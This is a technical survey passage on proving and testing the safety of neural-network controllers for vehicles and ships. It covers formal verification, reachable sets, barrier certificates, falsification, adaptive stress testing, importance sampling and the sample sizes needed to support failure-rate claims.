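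The last two columns matter most to anyone who wants to use a proof in a safety argument. SobolBox samples inputs and reports a property as proved when it finds no violation, so its "proofs" are informed guesses. The other errors are harder to dismiss because they come from tools designed to be sound. The organisers introduced the tolerance after finding that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because hardware varies in how it rounds numbers. The tolerance led them to accept more counterexamples, which exposed more claimed proofs as wrong. Many of these cases may involve violations too small to matter on a road, but a proof is supposed to rule out every violation.

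Verifiers are complex programs and can have bugs. To catch these, one benchmark contains only networks with a deliberately hidden counterexample that ordinary searches rarely find, so any proof a verifier reports is almost certainly wrong. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, an assessor can reduce the risk by running two tools that work on different principles, such as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

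The size of a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The 2025 benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified concern small changes to the pixels of particular images. In another benchmark, the task is to determine whether an indoor robot's classifier still recognises an object when the robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is far less than a camera shakes on a moving car.

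### Following the vehicle step by step

Verifying the network alone leaves out the feedback between its commands and its next inputs. One way to include it is to calculate the reachable set, which contains every state that the vehicle can get into from a given set of starting states. The calculation repeats the following steps:

1. Take a set of possible states, such as all gaps from 79 to 100 metres and all speeds from 30 to 30.2 metres per second.
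2. Bound the network's output over the whole set.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach before the next command, for any output within those bounds and any allowed disturbance.
4. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, including at moments between commands.
5. Start again from the new set, until the chosen time has passed.

A program can rarely calculate the exact set of states the vehicle can reach, so it uses a simpler shape that is certain to contain that set. This keeps the method sound, because if the larger shape avoids every unsafe state, so does the vehicle in the model. If the shape touches an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the vehicle may never reach that state.

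The excess can grow at every step. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre to either side of the centre of its lane, and its policy removes half of the offset at each step. After ten steps, the car is within a millimetre of the centre. Interval arithmetic treats the offset, in [−1, 1], and the correction, in [−0.5, 0.5], as unrelated, so it calculates a new offset in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the calculated range extends 58 metres to each side. (The numbers here and in the next example are invented.) Linear bounds preserve the link between the offset and the correction. If they show that the correction is half the offset, give or take 5 centimetres, the calculated range shrinks towards a limit of 10 centimetres on each side.

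The shape of the set also matters. Suppose a ship's radar places another vessel somewhere in a square 100 metres wide, with sides parallel to the ship's axes. When the ship turns 45 degrees, this square is tilted relative to the new axes, and the smallest upright square around it is 141 metres wide. After eight such turns, the ship has completed a full circle. If the program draws a new upright square after each turn, the final square is 1,600 metres wide, although the actual uncertainty hasn't changed.

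Current tools use more flexible shapes. A zonotope is a centre point plus a list of directions in which the state can vary, and it can rotate without growing. A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial of the starting conditions, plus a small interval that bounds the remaining error. Tools also divide the starting set and analyse each part, which gives tighter results but takes longer.

### The 2026 competition for closed-loop systems

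Another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, some of which have several controllers or requirements. In the table, "holds" means at least one tool proved the requirement, and "fails" means at least one tool found a run that violates it. The times are for the tools that gave the stated answer.

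| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Holds | 0.1–3 s |
| Sliding cart with rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s | Holds for all three controllers | 0.04–66 s |
| Simple car model (unicycle) | 4 | 10 s | Holds | 7–11 s |
| Vertical aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | Holds for some starting climb rates, fails for others | Under 0.4 s |
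| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Holds | 0.6–4 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | Holds for one controller, fails for the other | 67–825 s to prove, 0.4–6 s to disprove |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Fails | 2–7 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Holds | 3–7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Holds | 33–3,466 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | Holds for both controllers | 2–412 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Open, except for a smaller starting set | 227 s for the smaller set |
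| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Open | – |

The cruise control benchmark is the closest to ordinary driving. A car travelling at about 30 metres per second follows another that suddenly slows down. The rear car's network, which has five layers of 20 neurons, must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does so for 5 seconds, or about 150 metres of road.

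More state variables don't always make a problem harder. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified the quadrotor, which has 12 variables, in 33 seconds. No tool verified the docking spacecraft, which has only four, because its speed limit depends on its distance from the other craft, and this gives the set of safe states a curved boundary. The pole on a cart is hard because its network issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so 10 seconds contain 500 steps, and the excess can grow at each one.

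None of the benchmarks involves a ship. Describing a ship's motion on a flat sea takes six variables (position, heading and the corresponding speeds), and a seven-minute encounter with one command every 10 seconds would take 42 steps. The quadrotor benchmark has 50 steps, so verifying an encounter at sea looks possible in principle. But a second ship would add variables, and the requirement would have to cover everything its crew might do.

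The robot benchmark shows that developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. One of its two controllers was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states, which favours a network whose output changes little across each set. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. A developer who plans to seek a proof therefore has good reason to consider verification time when choosing a training method.

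Small differences in the model can reverse the result of a verification. Three tools modelled the single pendulum's network as issuing a command every 0.05 seconds and holding it until the next, and they proved the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that acts continuously, and in that model the pendulum misses its target. Readers of a proof about a car should likewise check how often the model updates the commands.

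Progress from year to year is slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) summarises the previous edition, which had five tools and the same 12 benchmarks. The returning tools settled almost the same problems in 2026, though JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Barrier certificates

A car has to stay safe for the whole trip, and step-by-step calculation covers only a fixed time. A barrier certificate removes the time limit. It is a function B of the state x that meets three conditions:

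- B(x) ≤ 0 for every state in which the vehicle may start.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B is also at most zero one step later, whatever the disturbance.

B is at or below zero when the vehicle starts, and the third condition keeps it there at every later step. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the vehicle can never reach one.

Suppose that a car travelling at speed v is d metres from a stationary obstacle and can brake at b. A natural choice is

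B = v²/(2b) − d

which is the stopping distance minus the available distance. If the car moves continuously, the third condition becomes a requirement that B must not increase at any point where it equals zero. When the car accelerates at a, B changes at the rate v(a + b)/b. This is zero or less only if a ≤ −b, so the policy must brake at full strength or harder whenever the stopping distance equals the distance to the obstacle. At 15 metres per second with b = 6 metres per second squared, for example, it must do so at 18.75 metres.

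This turns a question about driving for an unlimited time into one about the network's output for certain inputs, which a network verifier can in principle answer. Finding B is the hard part. Researchers often train a second network as B, then try to prove the three conditions over the whole range of states. The 2025 network competition included nine control tasks of this kind, with two to six state variables. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on such proofs, reports that many earlier methods scale poorly to higher dimensions. Some vehicles also evaluate a barrier function while operating to correct unsafe commands.

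### Staying inside an envelope already proved safe

Control engineers have proved many rules for safe braking, steering and collision avoidance, either by hand or with theorem provers. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, presents VerSAILLE, a method for applying those proofs to neural networks.

One approach starts from a control envelope, which states which commands are acceptable in each situation. A network can learn to choose among the acceptable commands to save energy or give passengers a smoother ride. An engineer uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a vehicle never collides if its commands always stay within the envelope. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every acceptable command preserves.

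An example with invented numbers shows what an envelope contains. A car at 30 metres per second follows another at 20. Both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the rear car's policy issues one command per second. The rear car needs 90 metres to stop and the front car 40. If the front car brakes at once, the rear car needs the following gap for each command:

| Command for the next second | Gap needed (m) |
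|---|---|
| Brake fully | 50.0 |
| Keep the same speed | 80.0 |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 93.4 |

At a gap of 85 metres, the envelope allows the car to brake or keep its speed but not to accelerate. The invariant is that the gap is large enough for full braking to prevent a collision, which here means at least 50 metres.

VerSAILLE converts the envelope into a formula that relates the network's inputs to its outputs. A network verifier then searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's command falls outside the envelope. Accelerating at 85 metres would be a counterexample. If a sound verifier establishes that no such state exists, every command preserves the invariant, so the next decision also starts from a state that satisfies it, and the car in the model never collides, however long the trip. Teuber and colleagues prove that this inference is valid for a broad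 class of networks.

The formulas contain squares and products, such as v²/(2b), while standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints. A second algorithm, Mosaic, divides the problem into parts and replaces each curved boundary with straight lines that enclose it. An ordinary verifier checks each part, and Mosaic tests any counterexample against the exact formula to see whether it is real or results from the approximation. If the network is unsafe, Mosaic can list every region of states in which the network breaks the envelope, and a developer can use this list for retraining. With these methods, Teuber and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios of the vertical aircraft collision-avoidance problem and found the unsafe regions in others.

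### A proved model and a simulated highway

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied this approach to highway driving. They first proved that an envelope similar to the one above prevents collisions between two cars, whether the controlled car is behind or in front. They then tested a network with two layers of 256 neurons that chooses between braking, keeping speed and accelerating. It did not crash in 1,000 runs in highway-env, a simulator that researchers often use to train driving policies.

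Verifying the network took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of states in which the network left the envelope. Runs sampled from these regions included 538 crashes. The problem had not been apparent in simulation because the simulated cars ahead rarely or never braked. When Prebet and colleagues made them brake more often, the same network crashed in 99.6 per cent of runs.

The researchers trained another network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where the front car had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop. It also completed 1,000 runs without a crash, this time with braking traffic. The verifier still found 11,059 regions in which the network's commands fell outside the envelope, and simulations based on those regions produced thousands of crashes. Neither network has therefore been proved safe. The proof covers the envelope, and it applies to a car only if something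 keeps the car's commands inside that envelope.

Some of the new crashes would have happened even if the car had braked fully, although according to the proof full braking should be enough. The fault lay in the simulator, highway-env, which moves the cars in short jumps, so whether two cars touch can depend on the length of the jump. The proved model describes continuous motion. The command "faster" had also worked differently in the model and the simulator. In the specification it never slows the car, but in the simulator it raised a target speed, and a car already above its target would brake.

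In each case, the mathematics was correct for the model and the simulator worked as programmed, but the two rested on different assumptions. Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. Developers who rely on both a proof and a simulator should compare their assumptions before trusting either, starting with how hard other vehicles can brake and what each command does.

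### Policies that use camera images

A verifier needs a description of the possible inputs. A range is enough for distances and speeds, but not for pixels, because most combinations of pixel values look like noise. No formula describes the images a camera could record on a real road.

One solution is to train a second network to generate the images. A benchmark in the network competition uses a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. The benchmark's designers attached an image generator to the front of the controller and treated the two as a single network. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, the error in its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The task is to prove that the steering command stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. An engineer can then analyse the aircraft's motion using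 that formula instead of the network.

In a similar benchmark for cars, a generator network draws a vehicle ahead at a given distance, in an image of at most 64 by 64 pixels. The verifier checks that a second network estimates this distance to within a small error.

Such proofs cover every image that the generator can produce for the chosen range of inputs, but not low sun, a dirty lens or a type of vehicle missing from the generator's training data. To use the result on a real road, a developer would have to compare generated images with real ones to show that the generator can reproduce what the camera will capture.

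### Rounding on the vehicle's computer

The network on the vehicle may also differ from the one in the proof. Onboard computers often run networks with 8-bit whole numbers to save time and energy (quantisation), while a verifier usually analyses the 32-bit or 64-bit version.

Suppose a network outputs accelerations between −8 and 8 metres per second squared. Eight bits can represent 256 values, about 0.06 apart, so rounding the output to eight bits can change it by up to 0.03. If a proof shows that the original network always brakes at 6.01 or harder, the quantised network might brake at only 5.98, below the required 6. Rounding the network's parameters adds further errors. In a network that chooses actions by score, these errors can change "wait" to "go" when the two scores are close.

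A developer can verify the quantised network itself, or prove a limit on how much its output differs from the original network's and require the original to meet the property by a margin larger than that limit. In either case, the proof applies to one exact set of parameters, so an update needs a new check. Similarly, a proof that assumes one vehicle mass and one braking strength doesn't cover a fleet in which they vary.

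### How much a proof about a small network is worth

The main objection to all these methods is that they prove properties of small networks in simplified worlds. The controllers in the 2026 closed-loop competition had at most a thousand neurons, and the largest model had 12 state variables. A robotaxi on a busy street must respond to dozens of road users, and Mitra and colleagues say the largest perception networks have billions of parameters. On this view, a developer who advertises a proof may lead people to trust the real vehicle more than the proof justifies.

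Defenders of verification reply that the proof doesn't have to cover the whole vehicle. An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, yet its advice could determine whether two aircraft collide. A car can have a large network that plans a comfortable route through traffic and a small one that decides when to brake. If the small network has final control of the brakes, a proof about its outputs applies to the car's braking commands whatever the large network outputs.

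This reply is convincing if no other part of the software can override the small network and the network's inputs are accurate enough. In the car-following example, the car needed a gap of at least 80 metres to keep the same speed. If perception can overestimate the gap by up to 10 metres, the network should maintain the car's speed only when the estimated gap is at least 90 metres. A proof with that margin covers every error up to 10 metres, but the developer still has to show by testing that perception stays within that limit. This is difficult, but much narrower than testing every decision the car might make.

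A failed attempt at proof can still be valuable because it can reveal faults that simulations missed. The first highway network looked ready to use after 1,000 clean simulations, but the verifier found thousands of regions in which it violated the envelope. A developer who thought to make the simulated traffic brake could have found some of these crashes without the verifier.

The objection is strongest for networks trained end to end, which are usually too large to verify as a whole and may contain no small part that makes the critical decision. For a vehicle steered by such a network, the realistic option is to prove the safety of a separate component that checks the network's commands.

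## Searching for failures and estimating their rate

When a policy is too large to prove safe, developers run it in simulation, either to find situations in which it fails or to estimate how often it will fail in service. Testers should concentrate on dangerous situations to find failures, but to estimate a rate they have to know how often each situation occurs in real traffic. A search that produces 50 crashes in 1,000 runs doesn't mean that the policy crashes on 5 per cent of its journeys, and 1,000 ordinary journeys without a crash may leave serious faults undiscovered.

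### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a run that violates the specification. The tester describes a scenario by a list of numbers, such as another ship's starting position and its later changes of speed and course. An optimiser then looks for the numbers that give the lowest robustness, which is the margin by which the run satisfies the formula:

1. Choose starting values for the scenario.
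2. Run the policy in a closed loop and calculate the robustness of the run.
3. If the robustness is negative, save the scenario as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, use the scores so far to choose new values, and repeat until a counterexample appears or the allotted runs are used up.

Optimisers differ in how they carry out the fourth step. Simulated annealing changes one scenario at random and sometimes accepts a worse result, which helps it escape local optima. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of scenarios towards the best ones found so far. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws a batch of scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour the best of them. None of these methods needs access to the policy's internals, so they work on networks of any size.

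Müller and colleagues used all three to find encounters in which their ship policy broke the COLREGs. To avoid wasting runs on vacuous cases, such as ships that never meet, their program first changes the scenario until a rule applies, and only then tries to make the policy violate it. They also required the other ship to obey the rules, because the search could otherwise produce violations for which that ship was to blame.

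### Adaptive stress testing

The scenario with the lowest robustness may be so improbable that no vehicle will encounter it. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) treats this search as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program called the solver learns to disturb the vehicle.

At each step, the solver chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's pace or an error in a sensor reading. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes, the simulator applies the disturbance, simulates the vehicle's response, and returns the disturbance's probability and whether a failure has occurred. The solver's reward is typically the logarithm of that probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward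 is highest for the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car hits a pedestrian who sprints into the road, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The car also hits the pedestrian if its sensors slightly misplace the pedestrian (1 in 20), the pedestrian hesitates at the kerb (1 in 20) and the pedestrian then steps out (1 in 10). The probability of all three is 1 in 4,000. Together, these milder events score −8.3, which is higher than the sprint's −9.2, so the solver learns to produce them. A developer who looked only for extreme behaviour could miss them.

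Lee applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close. A differential version searches for situations in which one system fails and another does not, which is useful for comparing an update with its predecessor. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. Deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures, with less effort, than Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible disturbances.

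However, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the solver tends to find crashes the vehicle could not have avoided, and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

The probability of the most likely failure is also a poor guide to the overall failure rate. If one policy can fail in only one way, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and another can fail in a thousand separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million, the second fails about 100 times as often, even though its most likely failure is less probable.

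### How much a clean record shows

To estimate a rate, a tester needs trials that resemble service. Suppose that a policy fails in a fraction p of trials and that the trials are independent. The probability that N trials all succeed is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

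If N trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher than this, N clean trials would have less than a 5 per cent chance. After 1,000 clean trials, a tester can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. The approximation is slightly too cautious for small samples. For ten clean trials it gives 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/N.

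A thousand near-copies of one scenario don't count as a thousand independent trials. The formula also doesn't apply to scenarios from a falsification search, because the optimiser selects them for difficulty rather than for how often they occur in traffic.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by this rate is 275 million. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, according to their estimate, which Smith (2018) quotes in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying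 that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, a fleet would reach 275 million miles in just over two years, so mileage is less of an obstacle than it was. But the calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, and a new policy may change that risk. If an operator replaced its policy every quarter, each version would drive about 33 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would only show a death rate below 9 per 100 million miles, about eight times the rate for human drivers.

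Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates of 5 billion miles from RAND for a 20 per cent improvement, 5 billion from Volvo for 50 per cent, and 30 billion from Mobileye, a developer of driving systems, for 99.9 per cent. It criticises these models for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from a binomial distribution, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

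### Importance sampling

Simulated miles are cheaper, but a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic also produces very few crashes. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common than they are in reality and then corrects for the change. Each simulated crash counts with a weight:

weight = probability of the scenario in real traffic / probability of the scenario in the test

In an example with invented numbers, the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of 10,000 encounters. The policy crashes in a tenth of the hard-braking encounters and in no others, so its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 encounters. A tester has time for 1,000 runs.

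| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with hard braking | 0.01% | 50% |
| Expected number of crashes | 0.01 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Expected estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 1 in 100,000 |

Ordinary sampling and importance sampling both give the correct crash rate on average. With ordinary sampling, however, the tester will almost certainly see no crash and learn only that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. Importance sampling gives an estimate with a typical error of about 14 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need 5.3 million runs to be as precise.

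The method works well here because the tester knew which event was dangerous. Suppose the policy also crashes in 1 of 50,000 encounters without hard braking, perhaps because of a rare sensor fault. The true rate is now about 3 in 100,000. Only 500 of the runs have no hard braking, so there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them includes such a crash and the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000. In the other 1 per cent of cases, a crash with a weight of about 2 makes the estimate nearly 70 times too high. The method is still unbiased, since these errors average out over many repetitions, but a tester who uses it once will probably report about a third of the true rate.

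*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues for estimating such probabilities instead of trying to prove that a car behaves correctly. If a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, whether it behaved correctly depends on the danger to others and on the wording of the specification. The paper therefore gives each simulation run a safety score and estimates how often the score falls below a threshold in normal traffic. This avoids an all-or-nothing definition of correctness, but someone still has to choose the score and the threshold.

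Real traffic also has far more variables than the braking example. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that these vehicles are hard to make safe mainly because rare events are combined with many variables. If a tester doubled the probability of each of 20 independent manoeuvres, a run that contained them all would have a weight of about one millionth. A few runs with unusually large weights could then dominate the estimate. It is better to leave most of the traffic alone and change only the decisions that matter.

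### Virtual traffic that behaves dangerously

Shuo Feng and colleagues described a way of doing this in *Nature* in 2023. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), they removed the uneventful stretches from driving data and trained the neural networks that control background vehicles on the dangerous moments that remained. They then drove a real autonomous car on an urban and a highway test track, surrounded by virtual vehicles that made dangerous manoeuvres.

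The university reports that this sped up testing "by thousands of times". It also reports a 99.99 per cent reduction in test miles, which would be a factor of 10,000, and a factor of one thousand in its headline. The gain was clearly large, but its size depends on the vehicle, because the method saves more ordinary miles when crashes are rarer.

Such a method needs to recognise dangerous moments before a crash. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, train a model to predict the probability of a safety-critical event within a given time. They say that earlier predictors either raised too many false alarms or missed real dangers. They train their model in stages, gradually increasing the share of dangerous cases in the data.

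Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a framework for independent testers that combines fixed scenarios with importance sampling in simulated traffic. The fixed scenarios check basic skills, much like a human driving test, while the simulated traffic covers whole trips and yields a crash rate. They argue that testers need to estimate the overall crash rate as well as run the fixed scenarios, because systems based on deep learning don't always behave in the same way.

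In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same researchers applied the framework to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and tested 14 skills. To test how it responds to a car that cuts in, they took 11,701 recorded examples and graded possible test cases by how hard the autonomous car would have to brake. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant that the system failed the skill. Autoware passed six skills. It hit pedestrians or other vulnerable road users in 79 per cent of cases where they crossed away from a crosswalk, but had no collisions in 50 cases at a crosswalk. Having no collisions in 50 cases is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of almost 6 per cent in cases chosen the same way.

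In the simulated traffic, Autoware crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The tests also showed that it sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts, a fault that its developers then fixed. These results are useful for improving Autoware, but they are an easy test of importance sampling, because at that crash rate ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A harder test would be a car that crashes about as rarely as a human driver, where a tester can't easily check the estimate with ordinary simulation.

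### Checking the simulator

If the simulator is inaccurate, the failure rate it gives will be wrong, however precise the estimate is. Engineers therefore have to check how accurately the simulator models the vehicle's motion, the sensors and other traffic, and whether complete simulated runs match real ones.

Testers can check the simulated vehicle's motion by sending the same commands to the real and simulated vehicles and comparing their paths. In an invented example, a simulated car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, while the real one brakes at 6 and responds 0.2 seconds later. From 15 metres per second, the real car needs 5.7 metres more to stop. Any simulated run from that speed in which the car stopped less than 5.7 metres from an obstacle could have been a collision in the real car, so testers should either correct the simulator or require a larger margin.

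To check the simulator's sensor models, engineers can recreate a recorded scene in the simulator and compare the perception network's errors on the real and simulated data. They should compare how long errors last as well as how common they are, because different patterns of error can produce the same average. A network that misses a pedestrian in every tenth image can recover at once, but if it misses the pedestrian in ten images in a row, the car may not brake in time. Early tools often used simplified sensor models. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, left more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians to later work.

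Simulated traffic has to react to the vehicle. If the tester replays recorded traffic and the autonomous car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind, whose path is fixed, may drive into it. The simulator would then report a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided. If simulated drivers are too considerate, the tester can miss real faults in the policy, as happened in the highway simulator where the cars ahead rarely braked.

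Liu and colleagues checked their traffic model against crash records. Their simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan from 2016 to 2021. An overall rate can match by chance if too many crashes of one type offset too few of another. The researchers therefore also compared the types and locations of simulated crashes with records from Ann Arbor, and found a close match. They had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

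This is good evidence that the model reproduces crashes between human drivers, though it would be stronger if the model had been built without the crash records. It does not show how people behave around an autonomous car. They may follow it too closely or be surprised when it brakes.

Track tests check complete runs. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 on two of the 14 skills, and it passed both. They also tested a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware in adversarial traffic. They present these tests as a demonstration that the method works on real vehicles, not as a full assessment. Testing a real car in virtual traffic removes the need to simulate the car's motion. But a real camera can't see a virtual vehicle, so the test system usually has to feed the virtual traffic to the car's software as data, and the test therefore provides little evidence about perception.

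### Training a ship on its own failures

Müller and colleagues used falsification in training as well as testing. At every training iteration, their program searches for 16 new encounters in which the current policy breaks a rule, with up to 320 simulated runs for each. It adds the results to a pool of 1,024 encounters, discarding the oldest, and the policy then trains on this pool. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary policy on random encounters, after 90 tuning runs to make it as strong as possible.

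| Result | Ordinary policy | Policies trained on searched encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Random encounters in which a rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Compliance in those encounters | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Reached the goal in random encounters | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Compliance in searched encounters, where a rule applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The ranges cover the three optimisers, which performed almost equally well, so the choice of optimiser seems to matter much less than the decision to search at all.

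The largest difference, in the last row, is also the least reliable, because the researchers took the searched encounters from the pools on which the new policies had trained. The improvement in compliance from 78 to about 90 per cent on random encounters is more convincing, because those encounters resembled the ordinary policy's training and so favoured it. Even so, breaking a rule in about one encounter out of ten would be unacceptable in service.

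The new policies made larger turns to avoid the other ship, and they reached the goal much less often. The time limit may explain part of this drop, because a ship that makes a wide turn may run out of time. An encounter lasts 20 minutes, in which a ship at 7.5 metres per second covers 9 kilometres, and the goal is roughly 8 to 12 kilometres away. Even so, the result shows why developers should report how often a policy completes its task as well as how often it obeys the rules.

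### From a simulator to a 17-ton vessel

Falsification can expose a policy's bad decisions in a simulator, but not differences between the simulator and the sea. *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tries to address those differences. Its simulator calculates the forces from the water, the propeller and the rudder, and checks for collisions along the whole path between time steps. During training, it varies the current and adds small errors to the observations and commands (domain randomisation), so the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions instead of relying on one exact model. The policy uses recent observations to estimate how the vessel is responding, and a separate check blocks any heading that would soon lead to a collision.

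The vessel had to cross a coastal area or enter a port. Each task used a map 2 kilometres square with three fixed and three moving obstacles. Cui and colleagues compared their policy with two other learned policies, one rewarded for avoiding collision courses and the other for following the COLREGs, and with a controller that used only collision geometry.

| Method | Success near the coast | Success in the port |
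|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% |
| Learned, rewarded for following the COLREGs | 83% | 77% |
| Learned, rewarded for avoiding collision courses | 77% | 47% |
| Collision geometry only | 70% | 67% |

The researchers trained three versions of each learned policy and ran each version ten times per map. With 30 runs per map, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 78 to 99 per cent for a success rate of 93 per cent, and about 65 to 94 per cent for a success rate of 83 per cent. The advantage over the policy rewarded for following the COLREGs could therefore be partly luck. The advantage in the port over the policy rewarded for avoiding collision courses is much clearer. A run counted as a success if the vessel reached the goal without a collision, even if it broke the COLREGs. The moving obstacles followed their routes without reacting.

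The team then ran the policy on a 17-ton uncrewed vessel at sea without further training. The vessel travelled at 10 knots, with an operator on board who could take over. The coastlines and fixed obstacles existed only on its chart. The software added real ships nearby, using the positions they broadcast. The vessel reached its goal smoothly and without a collision. A version trained without domain randomisation kept oscillating around its course, and one that could not use past observations steered erratically and collided with obstacles.

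These comparisons are good evidence that both features help a policy transfer from simulation to a real vessel. Cui and colleagues show the vessel's tracks but give no success rate for the sea trials, and a few runs without a failure would set only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. A cargo ship also weighs thousands of times more than this vessel and takes much longer to turn or stop.

### Recorded tracks and the arithmetic at sea

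Large ships broadcast their position, course and speed through the automatic identification system (AIS), so researchers have records of real encounters. Müller and colleagues describe how researchers can extract encounters directly from these tracks, generate new ones with the same statistics, or favour those with the highest risk. Others test on a fixed set, as Patil and colleagues did with the Imazu encounters, a standard collection of ship meetings. A fixed set makes systems easy to compare, but a developer can tune a policy to pass it.

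Recorded tracks mostly show encounters that crews resolved early, so dangerous ones are rare. The tracks also contain the crews' reactions to each other, so if a tester replaces one crew with the policy, the other ship will still make its recorded turn, even if the policy has already steered out of the way. To get a realistic test, the tester can use the recording up to the start of the encounter and let a simulated crew steer the other ship from then on.

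Trials at sea are better measured in encounters than in miles, because a ship can sail for days without meeting another. Suppose, for illustration, that an autonomous ship averages five relevant encounters a day. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it breaks the rules in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, it would need 30,000 encounters without a violation, or more than 16 years of sailing. Ten identical ships would need about 20 months, and their software could not change during that time.

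Simulated encounters also count as trials only when a rule applies. If the ordinary policy violated no rules in 10,000 of Müller and colleagues' random scenarios, only about 2,100 of those scenarios would count, and the upper limit on the violation rate would be 1 in 700 instead of 1 in 3,300.

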